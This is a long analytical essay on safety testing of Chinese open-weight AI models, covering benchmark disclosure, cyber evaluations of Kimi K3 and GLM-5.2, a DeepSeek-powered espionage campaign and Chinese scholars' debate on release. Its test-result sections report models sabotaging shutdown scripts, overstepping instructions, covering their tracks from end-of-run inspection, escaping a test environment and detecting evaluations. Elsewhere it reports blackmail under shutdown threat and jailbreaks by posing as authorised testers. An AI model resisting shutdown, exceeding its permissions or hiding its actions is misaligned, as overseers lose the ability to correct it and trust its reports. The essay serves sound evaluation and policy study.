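CAICT tests models more regularly than any university group and has published results from its AI Safety Benchmark every quarter. In the last quarter of 2024 it tested seven language models and nine models that also handle images, one of them from DeepSeek, against several types of attack. One was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. *ChinAI #315*, an issue of a newsletter on Chinese AI, notes that CAICT does not attach scores to named companies, so the results cannot help anyone choose a model or compare open models with closed ones.

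The newsletter also found that later editions of CAICT's benchmark covered less than the first, from April 2024, which included questions on whether a model sought power or was hostile to humanity. SuperCLUE-Safety, another Chinese benchmark, had not added new models for about a year and a half. New benchmarks continue to appear, such as *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which covers frontier risks and was developed at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A benchmark is useful for judging releases only if its owners keep testing new models and name the models they test.

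### Refusals, ability and altered models

Refusals can lower a score on a test of ability, as they did for the Hangzhou laboratory's model in the earlier example. This may also have happened in a real test, PACEbench, where xAI's closed Grok 4 scored only 0.012, far below weaker models. Grok 4 may have refused to attack, or it may have worked badly with the testing software, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. The cause matters little to an API customer, but knowing it is essential for judging an open model.

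The same problem affects combined scores. Concordia AI's risk index seems to weigh a model's capability against its safety, since the highly capable GPT and Claude families have consistently low risk in all four areas. The index for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then fell in cyber, biology and chemistry. If it fell because those companies trained their models to refuse more, the improvement would disappear once someone removed the refusals. An index for open models would be more informative if it reported capability separately, or measured safety after an attack on the weights.

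Tse and colleagues explain that ordinary tests, in which the evaluator sends questions and reads answers, give only a lower bound on the worst a model could do, so they want open models tested again after hostile fine-tuning. They cite work by OpenAI researchers, who fine-tuned open-weight models for biological and cyber misuse and compared them with other open and closed models. They also cite evidence that the gap between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them widens as models grow. If that holds for the largest Chinese models, results from small ones would underestimate the danger.

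Shanghai AI Laboratory probably has the skills for such tests, since it ran most of the open models itself and fine-tuned models for its study of deception. But a laboratory that trains a model to help with biological weapons must then guard that model, and publishing the method in detail could help others repeat it. The laboratory could still publish the score and keep the method and the altered model private.

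Benchmark scores are even weaker evidence of real harm. The laboratory acknowledges that the most direct way to measure biological risk is an uplift study, in which some volunteers attempt a task with AI help and others without it, but it used automated tests instead. Such tests show whether a model can answer a question, but not whether a novice would ask the right one, obtain the materials or notice a mistake. They can also understate the risk, because models increasingly behave differently when they detect a test, as Tse and colleagues warn.

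Public benchmarks can also overstate an open model's capabilities, because the questions or discussions of them may end up in its training data and raise its score. Private tests avoid this, but outsiders have to trust whoever ran them. That is hardest when a developer tests its own model, because it has a commercial interest in the results and decides which tests to run, which version to test and which results to publish. The Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI are better placed than developers because they compare many companies' models under one procedure.

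### The SemiAnalysis count

The best-known figure on Chinese safety testing measures how often companies publish results, not how dangerous their models are. In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reported that nine Chinese developers had published safety results for only 3.6% of their models. The figure reached the press through a Reuters story by Eduardo Baptista, published in French as *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats des tests de sécurité que pour 3,6 % des modèles mis sur le marché*. The same figures appear in English in The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

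SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 releases between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. It found that 31 had a safety result it could match to a specific model, and that only nine, or 1.1% of all the releases, had one at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813. The remaining 13 presumably came with safety information too general to count.

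Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains the method in more detail. The researchers collected 741 models meant for products and 116 research models, and recorded when each appeared and whether its weights were available. They then searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for numbers or substantive findings about topics such as harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy or dangerous capabilities. They did not count statements that a company had trained a model to be safe. DeepSeek's public description of its training falls into this category because it mentions safety evaluations and simulated attacks but does not link any result to a particular release.

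The counting rules lower the percentage because SemiAnalysis did not extend a result for a company's main model to its other sizes and versions. A developer that tested one model thoroughly and released it in ten sizes would score one out of ten. SemiAnalysis therefore warned against using the companies' percentages to rank their safety. Counting model families would probably give a higher figure. Reuters gave no equivalent count for American companies, although it noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major models.

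SemiAnalysis also reported that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests of dangerous capabilities in all three of cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. This finding depends less on how SemiAnalysis counted, and DeepSeek's results for R1 did not change it.

SemiAnalysis itself says that companies could have tested their models privately, and an untested model may be harmless. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mentions an anonymous source's claim that DeepSeek tests for dangerous capabilities before release but does not report it. Nobody can check this claim, so it is weak evidence. The safety assessments that companies submit for filing are firmer evidence that some unpublished testing takes place. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) thought that China's rules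 on labelling and incident reporting gave Chinese firms stronger basic accountability than Western ones on some measures.

Many of the 857 models are also probably too weak to add much risk. In Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests, the smallest Qwen and Llama models solved no hacking puzzles. Requiring a full set of biological and cyber tests for every weak model would burden small developers for little benefit.

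This defence is much less convincing for the most capable open models. A company could pass the filing tests without learning whether its model would help with malware or weapons. Regulators also keep the results private, but the people who must decide whether to download, host or defend against a model are often outside China. SemiAnalysis found 22 releases whose safety results appeared only after launch, too late to inform the decision to publish the weights.

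## 2026: what outside testers found in Chinese open models

Foreign governments, a safety non-profit and two Chinese groups tested Chinese models in 2026 and published the results. The best open models trailed the leading American ones at hacking, usually by some months, and refused few requests for help with an attack. In October the American security company CrowdStrike described an espionage campaign that ran mostly on a DeepSeek model.

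### Kimi K3 before the weights came out

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published results from cyber tests of the model. Moonshot could therefore have considered these results before it released the weights.

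*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only some of the two institutes' usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. The weights were not yet public, so the testers presumably reached Kimi K3 through a hosted service. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 more as an outside user of the weights would, by running the model itself on cloud chips. It then repeated one of DeepSeek's published tests to check that it had set the model up correctly.

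The first Kimi K3 test, ExploitBench, consists of 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. For each flaw, the model has to write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to attack the program. It starts by reproducing a crash and works up to "arbitrary code execution", where the attacker can run any code on the target. The second test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

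| Model | Weights | ExploitBench score | Average step reached in "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading American models | Closed | 76.2% | 28.5 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32.2% | 17 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 24.4% | 11 |

According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench, while the leading American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. The two best American models completed it in six and seven of ten. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. The simulated network was easier than a real one in some respects, because it had no defenders, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers had built in a route to the end. An attacker who can try ten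 times needs only one success, but if the network is defended, the nine failures might expose the attack.

When the testers asked for exploits and network attacks, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting them. If the testers used a hosted service, any filters Moonshot had placed around the model also failed. The assessment does not show how much weaker these safeguards were than American ones, because the institutes had switched off safeguards that ordinary customers encounter in the closed American models to measure those models' full ability.

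The journalists Ding and Anderson reported in November that Kimi K3 also broke out of a UK AISI testing environment but did not try to breach other companies' websites.

### GLM-5.2 and the size of the gap

SaferAI, an AI safety non-profit, tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on hacking and biology. It found the model only a few months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it.

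SaferAI could therefore compare refusals clearly, but hacking ability only incompletely. CAISI and UK AISI avoided this problem by switching off the American models' safeguards. As an outside group, SaferAI could not do this for a model on Anthropic's servers.

CAISI (2026) also tested GLM-5.2, finishing on 8 July, about three weeks after Z.ai released the weights. In its full assessment, CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open model at its release, and that they were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out about four months earlier, in February. GLM-5.2 was weaker than Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which were already available to the public. Z.ai had published no cyber results, so in those first weeks people deciding whether to guard against the model had little evidence except early tests by security firms.

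In those early tests, Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 level with leading American models at investigating security incidents and discovering vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). These findings don't necessarily contradict the less favorable later results, because finding a flaw is a different skill from writing a working exploit for it. GLM-5.2 seems to have been much closer to the American models at finding flaws than at writing exploits.

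Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, shows the same split. The company reported that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, which tests how well a model finds known vulnerabilities, but trailed both on ExploitBench (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). If Z.ai's own figures hold up, Chinese models lag least at finding vulnerabilities, a skill that defenders need as much as attackers do.

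CAISI's estimates of the lag also vary with what it measures. It estimated that DeepSeek V4 trailed American models by roughly eight months in general capability, while GLM-5.2 trailed them by about four months in hacking.

### How DeepSeek models responded to shutdown

Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 tests on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 and published them on 26 October 2026. The group ran them through DeepSeek's public API between 4 and 25 October, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. DeepSeek released this version on 17 October, so the earlier runs presumably covered the older versions that Fangcun used for comparison.

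Rzeczpospolita's *Sztuczna inteligencja sabotowała mechanizm wyłączania. Niepokojące wyniki badań* describes the shutdown test. The model worked through a series of maths problems on a simulated Linux computer, then received a warning that doing the next problem would start a script that ended its work. It could accept this or edit the script and carry on. It disabled the script in 39% of runs when it had only the warning, and in 2.56% when the instructions also told it to allow the shutdown.

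Fangcun's researchers said this did not mean the model consciously wanted to avoid being switched off. A simpler explanation is that the model had been told to solve problems and treated the script as an obstacle. Fangcun found similar behaviour in a longer task, where the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory although its instructions forbade this. In other runs it changed the computer's settings to get around a restriction and then changed them back, so someone who inspected the computer only at the end might have found nothing wrong.

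The newer model was safer than earlier V4 versions in several tests, including ones on blackmail and access to dangerous tools. American and other models also resist shutdown in similar experiments. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) found that some leading models interfered with the shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly told not to. The experiments are separate, so the comparison is rough, but 2.56% is fairly low beside that figure.

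In November, Concordia AI published an assessment of V4 Pro 0813, DeepSeek's flagship open-weight model. The model rewrote its shutdown script in 40% of the relevant tests, and in 12% when the testers added further safeguards, according to K-News' *DeepSeek пыталась сорвать свое отключение в 40% тестов* (2026). DeepSeek paid for the assessment, but Concordia AI said that the fee did not depend on the results and that DeepSeek could not revise or veto them, as Faisal (2026) reports in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*. Publishing such an unfavorable result makes this assurance easier to believe. Fangcun, which took no money, free computing power or special access from DeepSeek, got almost the same result for a different model.

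Both groups found that instructions or added safeguards made a large difference. DeepSeek can add them to its own service, but anyone running a downloaded copy has to add them independently, and many won't know about the problem.

Neither result predicts how often a DeepSeek model would resist shutdown in ordinary use. Fangcun said that the model often seemed aware it was being tested. The South China Morning Post's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* reports a Singapore laboratory's finding that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. This awareness can cause tests to miss bad behaviour, but it could also have inflated the 39% if the model treated the shutdown script as part of a puzzle with no real consequences.

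### Hackers using a DeepSeek model

On 29 October 2026 CrowdStrike published *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign*, about a hacking group with links to China. Starting on 17 October, Vapor Panda attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries, telecoms companies, and American defence and semiconductor firms.

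Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) describes how the attackers used ARTEX, a program that connects a language model to hacking tools. A main agent assigned planning and execution to other agents, and all of them recorded what they learned in a shared store. When one route into a network failed, they tried another. A human operator chose the targets and gave instructions in Chinese at important points. ARTEX ran mostly on DeepSeek, along with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify.

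The number of victims is uncertain. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine organisations. *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (Kapko, 2026) puts the total at 140, but that figure also includes organisations where CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that a break-in had succeeded (The Vanguard USA, *CrowdStrike*, 2026).

The clearest added harm was speed. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said a person typing commands managed up to 40 an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. The National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* quotes CrowdStrike's view that this "likely enables a single operator" to attack more targets with a wider range of techniques.

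The techniques were familiar, and some depended on material the group already had. To attack a Greek government body, the operator gave the agent a 2022 copy of a mail server directory. Apparently nobody had changed the keys in it since, so a capable hacker could have used them without AI.

The campaign also goes beyond what UK AISI and CAISI measured. They limited each attempt at "The Last Ones" to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. In a single intrusion, Vapor Panda's planning agents read about 1.4 billion. The two counts may not be equivalent, since an agent can read the same text many times. But a determined group can evidently devote far more resources to a target than the testers did, and can have a person step in when the model gets stuck. The test scores may therefore understate what such a group can do with an open model.

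CrowdStrike's findings are much weaker evidence about the effect of publishing weights. Its summary mentions DeepSeek and "another commercial LLM" but does not specify whether the hackers ran a downloaded model or used DeepSeek's API. If they used the API, DeepSeek could have closed the account, and keeping the weights private would not have prevented the attacks. ARTEX can also connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, so the hackers could have tried a closed model instead.

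CrowdStrike studied four hacker groups that attacked targets including health organisations in Argentina and government bodies in Brazil and Colombia between May and August. The groups mostly used versions of Claude, along with DeepSeek models, and often got past the safeguards by claiming to be running authorised security tests, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report.

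ARTEX's developer withdrew the code in October because of the misuse. As can happen with a released model, copies still circulate, and someone sells a commercial edition.

### Who is testing, and what the results mean

Most of these testers have something to gain. CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China over AI, and its reports compare the two countries' models directly. CrowdStrike sells protection against the attacks it describes, and its advice to potential victims includes installing a product like its own. Jack Clark publicised UK AISI's warning that defenders have "a short window to prepare" (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*). He co-founded Anthropic, whose closed models compete with the Chinese open ones.

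These interests do not all favour the same findings. Rating Kimi K3 well behind American models flatters American companies, but it also makes the release look less dangerous. UK AISI is not hostile to open models, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that some safety research, including the institute's own, needs access to the weights. The Chinese groups Fangcun and Concordia AI are a useful check because they found real faults in DeepSeek's models and had no obvious reason to embarrass a Chinese company.

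The companies have said little in reply. Z.ai did not respond when Axios asked for comment on GLM-5.2, including on Graphistry's suggestion that the company had trained it on outputs from American models. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to questions about Fangcun's report. Officials' clearest response to the Kimi K3 results was to allow the release of the weights. In November, Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that models' cyber abilities "will reach a threshold where it's actually possible to do harm". Weeks earlier, CrowdStrike had described harm that was already happening, but his remark makes sense if he meant attacks that people could not carry out without a model.

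The main disagreement is over how much weak safeguards matter when the model is less capable. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos argues that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk", and that a less capable model that refuses nothing may be the more dangerous one. His argument is convincing for unskilled users, who would otherwise have to get around the refusals or find an altered copy. Weak safeguards matter less for an experienced group, which can remove an open model's refusals anyway. GLM-5.2's weak safeguards also have a benefit, as Hugging Face's staff found when closed models blocked their investigation of an attack.

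The models' lag of several months offers little protection against experienced hackers, though. According to the Taiwanese firm TeamT5, cited in NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, Chinese state-linked groups more than doubled their attacks after handing routine work to AI. TeamT5 could not always identify the model, and the groups may have had other reasons to attack more often. But its account fits CrowdStrike's, in which a mid-ranking model was enough for a skilled operator who mainly needed help with the amount of work.

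This may concern Beijing less than it concerns Washington. Webster asks whether any attackers with the skill, money and motive to strike China are held back only by the lack of a better open model. Vapor Panda does not help answer this question, because it is linked to China and was spying on foreign governments and companies.

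## 2024 to 2026: how Chinese scientists and security think tanks weigh release

Chinese scholars of AI and security have defended open release because it lets outsiders find flaws, and some have also proposed keeping the most dangerous weights private. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua University, argued for openness in Paris in February 2025. In March 2026, Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), argued for holding some models back in an essay for *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*, a CISS collection on the misuse of AI by terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors. Neither scholar can set rules for companies, but CISS does commissioned research for the foreign, science and finance ministries, so officials probably hear what its staff think.

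### Fu Ying and Yoshua Bengio in Paris

Fu spoke on 10 February 2025 at a side event of the AI Action Summit, a few weeks after DeepSeek released R1. She was on a panel with Yoshua Bengio, who had led the *International AI Safety Report*. According to the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*, she argued that building AI on open-source foundations was the most effective way to keep it from causing harm, because it gave people "better opportunities to detect and solve problems". She added that the technology giants' lack of transparency made people nervous. Bengio replied that open source also gave criminals easy access to the technology, but conceded that outsiders could spot safety problems more easily in DeepSeek's assistant than in ChatGPT.

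Fu was more cautious in writing. In the Chinese text of CISS's *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025), she says that "at the present stage" open source carries risks but helps people find and fix security flaws promptly. The English version on the same page omits "at the present stage", as does her South China Morning Post article, *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (2025), which also acknowledges the risks. The Chinese wording allows for a different view of later models, though Fu did not say what would change her mind.

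She also said that open source fits the Chinese belief in developing AI to benefit people. That is a reason to release models whether or not release makes them safer. Liu Wei, who directs a human-machine interaction laboratory at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, similarly told the *Global Times* during the summit that open source promotes equality but that the world must guard against its misuse.

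Openness improves safety only if outsiders can see more of an open model than of a closed one, and someone then fixes the problems they find. Access to the weights helps with some research, such as testing how a model behaves after hostile fine-tuning. But Fangcun found the shutdown problem in DeepSeek's model through the public API, as it could have done with a closed model.

How quickly a known weakness gets fixed depends mostly on the developer, and openness did not make DeepSeek any quicker to fix one. *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* reports that the jailbreak China Media Project staff used on DeepSeek's website also worked on Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max, a closed model. OpenAI had closed the same loophole long before, and it terminated the testers' accounts after a single such prompt.

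A developer can also let outsiders examine a model without releasing it to everyone. CAISI and UK AISI tested closed American models with the safeguards switched off, and a Chinese company could share its weights with vetted researchers. Fu might object that companies would then choose their own critics and would rarely pick universities in poorer countries. That would be a good reason to publish models that pose little danger, but it would not address Bengio's worry about criminals, who have no interest in the repairs.

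### Xiao Qian's proposal to grade releases

CISS published its collection after holding talks in Munich in February 2026 with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss mediation organisation. The six contributors wrote separately and made no joint recommendation.

| Contributor | Concern about open models | Proposed response | When it would apply |
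|---|---|---|---|
| Lu Chuanying, Tongji University | Hostile groups get powerful tools cheaply, and responsibility is hard to trace | An international convention with minimum standards for safety review | Not specified |
| Xiao Qian, CISS | Users can remove safeguards, and abilities spread faster than rules | Release graded by capability | Before release |
| Sun Chenghao, CISS | Terrorists gain abilities close to those of states | Export controls; continuing duties for developers | Before and after release |
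| Li Qiang, China University of Political Science and Law | Open-sourcing makes misuse more likely | Limits on deploying high-risk models; identity checks | At deployment |
| Qi Haotian, Peking University | Open tools cross national borders | Stronger institutions, without broad limits on the spread of AI | Mainly after release |
| Zheng Lefeng, CISS | None stated | International agreement on the most dangerous uses | During use |

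Xiao considers the debate over open and closed models too simple. She accepts the usual objections to open models, but points out that closed ones concentrate power in a few companies and can also be misused. In her view, the danger comes from the rapid, uncontrolled spread of certain abilities, so developers should ask which abilities are safe to publish.

She suggests that developers could publish models for general reasoning or programming help. If tests show that a model has abilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or an advanced ability to deceive, its developer should restrict the release. Before publishing any weights, a company should test how non-experts might misuse the model and invite outside specialists in fields such as biosecurity to join the testing. It could then widen access in stages, forbid dangerous uses in the licence, and delay releasing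 the weights until safety research has matured.

Xiao describes this approach as an emerging international consensus. The rules Concordia AI and Z.ai wrote in November 2026 resemble hers and turn them into zones that a developer can apply. Her version contains no thresholds, so it is hard to tell how many models she would restrict. If a good score on a multiple-choice test such as WMDP-Bio counted as a weapons-related ability, almost every modern language model would qualify. If the rule required evidence that a model could guide a novice through laboratory work, it might cover very few models and would require much more expensive tests.

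Xiao's distinction between programming and dangerous abilities is also hard to apply. She lists cyberattacks first among the ways non-state groups could misuse AI, but does not include hacking in her examples of abilities that call for a restricted release. Because programming is a major selling point of the leading Chinese open models, a strict rule on hacking would affect many more releases than a rule on weapons.

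Developers also cannot release a model's general reasoning while withholding its knowledge of chemistry, because people download the whole model. They can try to leave dangerous material out of the training data, but Xiao's evidence suggests that this might not be enough. She describes tests that OpenAI ran with outside academics before it launched GPT-4 in 2023. Without safeguards, the model helped non-experts understand complex chemical processes faster than ordinary searching did. It had no secret data and helped by combining scattered public information, which a filter designed to catch sensitive documents could miss.

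### Controls on models that are already public

Sun Chenghao, an associate research fellow at CISS, describes terrorists' use of language models so far as scattered and experimental. Much of his evidence concerns propaganda and recruitment. After the March 2024 attack on the Crocus City Hall concert venue in Moscow, for instance, supporters of Islamic State's Khorasan branch circulated a video of an AI-generated newsreader reporting the group's claim of responsibility.

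Propagandists could use a fairly ordinary model that cannot help make weapons to translate slogans or write scripts, and Xiao's rule would allow its developer to publish it. Sun's proposal covers such models because it applies regardless of capability. He wants governments to make sure that their open-source companies and research institutes keep supervising the models they release.

He doesn't explain how a developer would supervise copies on other people's machines. Watching hosting sites and warning users would help honest operators, but would probably have no effect on a propagandist running a copy on a laptop. Chinese legal scholars disagree about how much a developer should owe the victims in such a case.

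Sun also proposes adding highly capable models to multilateral export controls. He cites an American rule of January 2025 that restricted exports of advanced chips and model weights. He acknowledges that governments have mostly used such controls to win a technological competition, but thinks they also keep powerful models away from unidentified users. The American rule is a poor precedent for open models because it exempted published weights, and the Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025. An export licence normally depends on knowing the buyer, but anyone can download a public file, so regulators would have to decide whether a developer may publish it at all. MOFCOM faces the same problem with its proposal of October 2026.

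Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University, explains why the threat of punishment may not deter hostile groups. They benefit from open models for free, while the governments of the countries they attack pay for the damage. Investigators often cannot identify the attackers, who therefore have little fear of retaliation. These groups may also combine an open model with commercial platforms and black-market tools, making it hard to establish which supplier was responsible.

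Lu therefore wants an international convention modelled on the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out ozone-depleting chemicals. It would set minimum standards for the safety review of open models, with regular assessments and a fund to help countries comply. The comparison partly works because only a few companies can train the most capable open models, just as a limited number of manufacturers made the chemicals. But a published model can be copied indefinitely, while the supply of a chemical eventually runs out once production stops, so the convention would have to apply before release. Lu does not specify what should happen to a model that fails review.

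Li Qiang, who directs an institute of military law, writes that open-sourcing increases the risk of unauthorised access. This makes more sense as a warning about private installations, like the poorly configured Ollama servers that China's cybersecurity centre found in 2025, than about the weights themselves, which anyone can download without authorisation.

Li wants companies to set red lines and restrict the deployment of high-risk models. He also recommends access controls, identity checks and watermarks. These are sensible rules for a company running a chatbot, but it is unclear whether Li would regard uploading a model's weights as deployment. If he would not, a developer could follow his advice on deployment by keeping a dangerous model off its website and still upload the weights to Hugging Face.

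He also claims that non-state actors can hardly use advanced AI responsibly, but he defines non-state actors so broadly that they include companies and universities. As worded, the claim would apply to most of the organisations that develop AI in China. He presumably had hostile groups in mind, and the claim is not a serious argument against open release.

### The cost of withholding models

Qi Haotian, a Peking University scholar of international relations, argues that the most serious risks come from a combination of conditions. For example, he says an AI tool for designing biological agents becomes highly dangerous only where laboratories are poorly supervised, people can obtain materials across borders, and practical know-how circulates online. He would rather strengthen institutions and coordination between regulators than broadly restrict the spread of AI, because broad restrictions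 could hold back poorer countries.

This is a good argument against judging a model by its test score alone. It is less reassuring about open weights, because a release reaches both well-supervised and badly supervised places. Qi himself warns that in some developing countries, even small hostile groups could use AI to cause disruption far beyond their normal means.

Qi suggests that China and the United States begin with modest joint steps, such as putting guardrails on models that can produce chemical or biological information. For open models, these guardrails would need to survive fine-tuning. His essay and Zheng's first appeared on the Brookings website, so they may put more emphasis on measures both governments could accept than they would if written for Chinese regulators.

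Zheng Lefeng, a doctoral researcher at CISS, compares AI with nuclear weapons in a way that bears on open models, though he does not discuss them. Governments have limited the spread of nuclear weapons partly by controlling scarce materials and partly by holding states responsible for the laboratories and companies on their territory. Zheng thinks the first method would fail for AI because models are easy to copy and civilians already use them everywhere. He proposes international agreement on the most dangerous uses instead.

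He also warns that users can exploit differences between countries' rules, which would limit what China could achieve alone. If Beijing stopped a company from publishing a model, attackers could look for a foreign one. This objection is limited for now, since Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models and a foreign replacement might be less capable or take months to appear. It would grow stronger if American or European developers caught up.

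Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai make the fullest case for the benefits of release. In *全球人工智能治理趋势*, a report published for the World AI Conference in July, Yao Xu and colleagues (2026) describe Chinese open models as an international public good. A Ugandan team used Qwen 3 to build Sunflower, a model that covers 31 of the country's languages. Singapore's national AI programme replaced Meta's Llama with Qwen as the base for its model of Southeast Asian languages.

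Part of their argument is about price. Companies usually charge for API access by the token, and models designed mainly for English may split a single word of Thai, Swahili or Amharic into several tokens or even more than ten. Users of those languages then pay more to say the same thing. Running a downloaded model ends the payments to a foreign provider, but the extra tokens still use computing power. The bigger advantage is that local teams can retrain the model on their own languages, as the Ugandans did. Many of these teams would lose this option if developers offered new models only through an API.

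Yao and colleagues also say that developing countries generally lack the means to identify, prevent and respond to AI risks, including AI-assisted cyberattacks. The countries with the most to gain from open models may therefore be the least able to defend themselves against their misuse. The Fudan scholars want richer countries to share threat information, safety tools and training. This would help even if open release continued, but a country can download a new model much faster than it can train people to defend its networks.

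### Whether a lag gives defenders time

If Chinese open models trail the best American ones, defenders may have time to prepare before an ability becomes freely available. Yao and colleagues, citing Stanford's AI Index, put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. Even a gap this small in scores could take months to close, as CAISI's estimates of the lag suggest.

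Even if open models take several months to match closed ones, the delay helps only if defenders can use it. The Fudan scholars write that an early version of Claude Mythos, a closed Anthropic model, found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in its first month of restricted testing, faster than people could repair them. If repairs take longer than the delay, many systems will still be exposed when a comparable open model arrives.

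Yao and colleagues warn that if this technology became public or fell into the wrong hands, attackers could paralyse critical infrastructure very quickly. That warning supports keeping such a model private, but they make it about an American product and do not apply it to Chinese open models, whose spread they welcome. This inconsistency will matter more as Chinese models approach the same ability.

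A lag can also give developers early warning. Xiao notes that in 2025 several AI companies could not rule out that their new models would substantially help novices develop biological weapons, and that they added extra safeguards. A Chinese laboratory that expected to reach the same level within months could use that time to prepare tests and clean its training data.

Xiao also cites a December 2025 RAND study that seems to support the argument that a model adds little risk if similar help is already available. RAND researchers asked three models from 2024 about making a live virus. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was open, while ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were closed. All three gave fairly accurate technical guidance, so at that time the open model offered an attacker little beyond what the closed ones did.

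But the comparison can change after release. The makers of a closed model can add safeguards or withdraw it, while Meta can't do either to copies of Llama that people have already downloaded. An open model that added almost no risk on its first day may become the easiest source of help once the closed alternatives start refusing. A developer that relies on this argument should ask whether alternatives exist now and how long they are likely to remain available.

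### Worry about losing control

Fu fears that humans could lose control of AI, but she supports open source and sees cooperation between governments as the remedy. She recalls telling Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, in 2019 that people should be able to keep AI under control if China and the United States worked together. If countries used advanced AI against each other, she said, the machines would be more likely to gain the upper hand.

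The Fudan scholars cite tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84% of scenarios when threatened with shutdown, and in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79% of runs. They recommend cleaner training data, models whose reasoning people can inspect, and training that rewards safety as well as performance. A developer could take these steps before either publishing a model or selling access to it. The scholars also warn that people may discover a technology's harms only when it has become too costly to control, but they use this to explain why regulation is hard to time and do not discuss model weights.

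Xiao is the CISS contributor who connects this danger with release, naming advanced deception as a reason to restrict a model. Her essay is mainly about misuse by people and does not explain this choice, but there is a good reason for it. A deceptive model may behave well during the tests meant to show whether it is safe to publish, and its developer might discover the problem only after others had copied it. In 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory put several reasoning models in its yellow zone for deception. A company that followed Xiao's advice would face the difficulty of deciding whether a result like that was serious enough to keep the weights private.

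## Legal scholars on responsibility for released models

While Xiao Qian and other security scholars ask which models a developer should hold back, Chinese legal scholars ask who should be liable when a third party alters a model's public weights and harm results. The CAC's rules for service providers do not settle this, and scholars have proposed answers in draft AI laws. The main drafts since 2024 would protect the developer, but one would do so only if the developer meets certain conditions.

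These drafts have no legal force. A team under Zhou Hui, who studies internet law at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, published three versions of a model law between 2023 and 2025. Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law and six colleagues, one of them an engineer at CAICT, wrote a separate draft that circulated in March 2024. Introducing *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*, a forum on Zhou's first version, Webster called that draft's connection to any eventual law uncertain. Officials have since committed to more research on AI legislation and to drafting a law, according to *中國人工智能立法：從防風險到求適配* (2026), an essay in a Hong Kong journal.

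### Control, foresight and gain

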